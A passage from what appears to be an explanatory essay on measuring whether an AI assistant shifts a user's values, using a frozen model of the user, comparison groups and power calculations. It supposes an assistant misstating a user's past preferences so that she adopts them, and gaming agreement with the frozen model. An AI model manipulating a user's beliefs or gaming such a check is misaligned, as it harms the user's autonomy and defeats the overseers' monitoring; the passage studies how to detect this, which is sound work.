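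The strong conclusion that people are blind to their own choices therefore looks doubtful. The weaker conclusion, that people often explain and defend an answer they did not give, is better supported and is enough to make self-report unreliable. The result after one week also holds up fairly well against the new criticism, because people who had silently spotted a false answer would have little reason to give it again a week later, unless explaining it had changed their minds. Still, people object more often when they hold a strong view, so Ruth would probably notice if her assistant claimed she had never liked music.

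She might not notice a smaller error. If the assistant wrongly tells her that she has always preferred quiet evenings, she might agree, explain why, and then come to prefer them. The record of her answers from before she used the assistant should therefore be somewhere the assistant cannot change it, and she should answer the questions again before she sees the old answers.

### Where the check can fail

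A frozen model of Ruth has no information about events after its date. If the quartet's cellist moves away, the model will keep predicting that Ruth keeps her Thursdays free. The comparison group corrects for this only when both groups experience similar events. Suppose the assistant helps many users find new jobs. The frozen models will make more mistakes about these users because their circumstances have changed most, and the mistakes will look like a change in values. Researchers can reduce the problem by updating the model on each person's circumstances but not on their opinions.

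The model's errors can also hide drift. Suppose a frozen model matches Ruth on 75 of 100 questions, and on the other 25 it gives the typical person's answer while hers is unusual. If the assistant gradually moves her to the typical answer on ten of those 25, her match with the model rises to 85. Her move toward typical answers would then look like a move toward her earlier self. Comparing her new answers directly with her recorded ones would reveal the ten changes, so the frozen model is most useful for questions she wasn't asked at the start.

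The questions may also influence people. In their meta-analysis *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) concluded that choosing between options changes how much people like them, even after accounting for the existing preferences that the choice reveals. Both groups answer the same questions, so this effect should mostly cancel out when they are compared. But the effect remains in daily use, where Ruth makes hundreds of choices from the assistant's shortlists.

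The short length of these experiments is a more serious problem. The longest followed people for about a month, while the example covers two years. If the 7-point change built up evenly, four weeks would produce less than 0.3 points. With 40 questions and the 8 points of ordinary fluctuation calculated above, a trial needs about 20 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the full change, but about 14,000 per group for the same chance of detecting the four-week change. Differences between people would raise both numbers. A two-year trial is therefore much more likely to detect slow drift, but it would be hard to find people willing to go without AI for that long, and participants who secretly used another assistant would make the effect look smaller.

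As in Alice's case, the developer should use the frozen model to detect possible changes in Ruth's values. Agreement with the model should not be a goal for the assistant, because that would give it a reason to keep Ruth as she was. When agreement falls, the developer should ask Ruth whether she welcomes the change.

If she does, the developer can freeze a new model but should keep the old one. A developer who replaced the model every month and compared Ruth only with the latest copy would see a change of about 0.3 points each time and miss the total change of 7 points.
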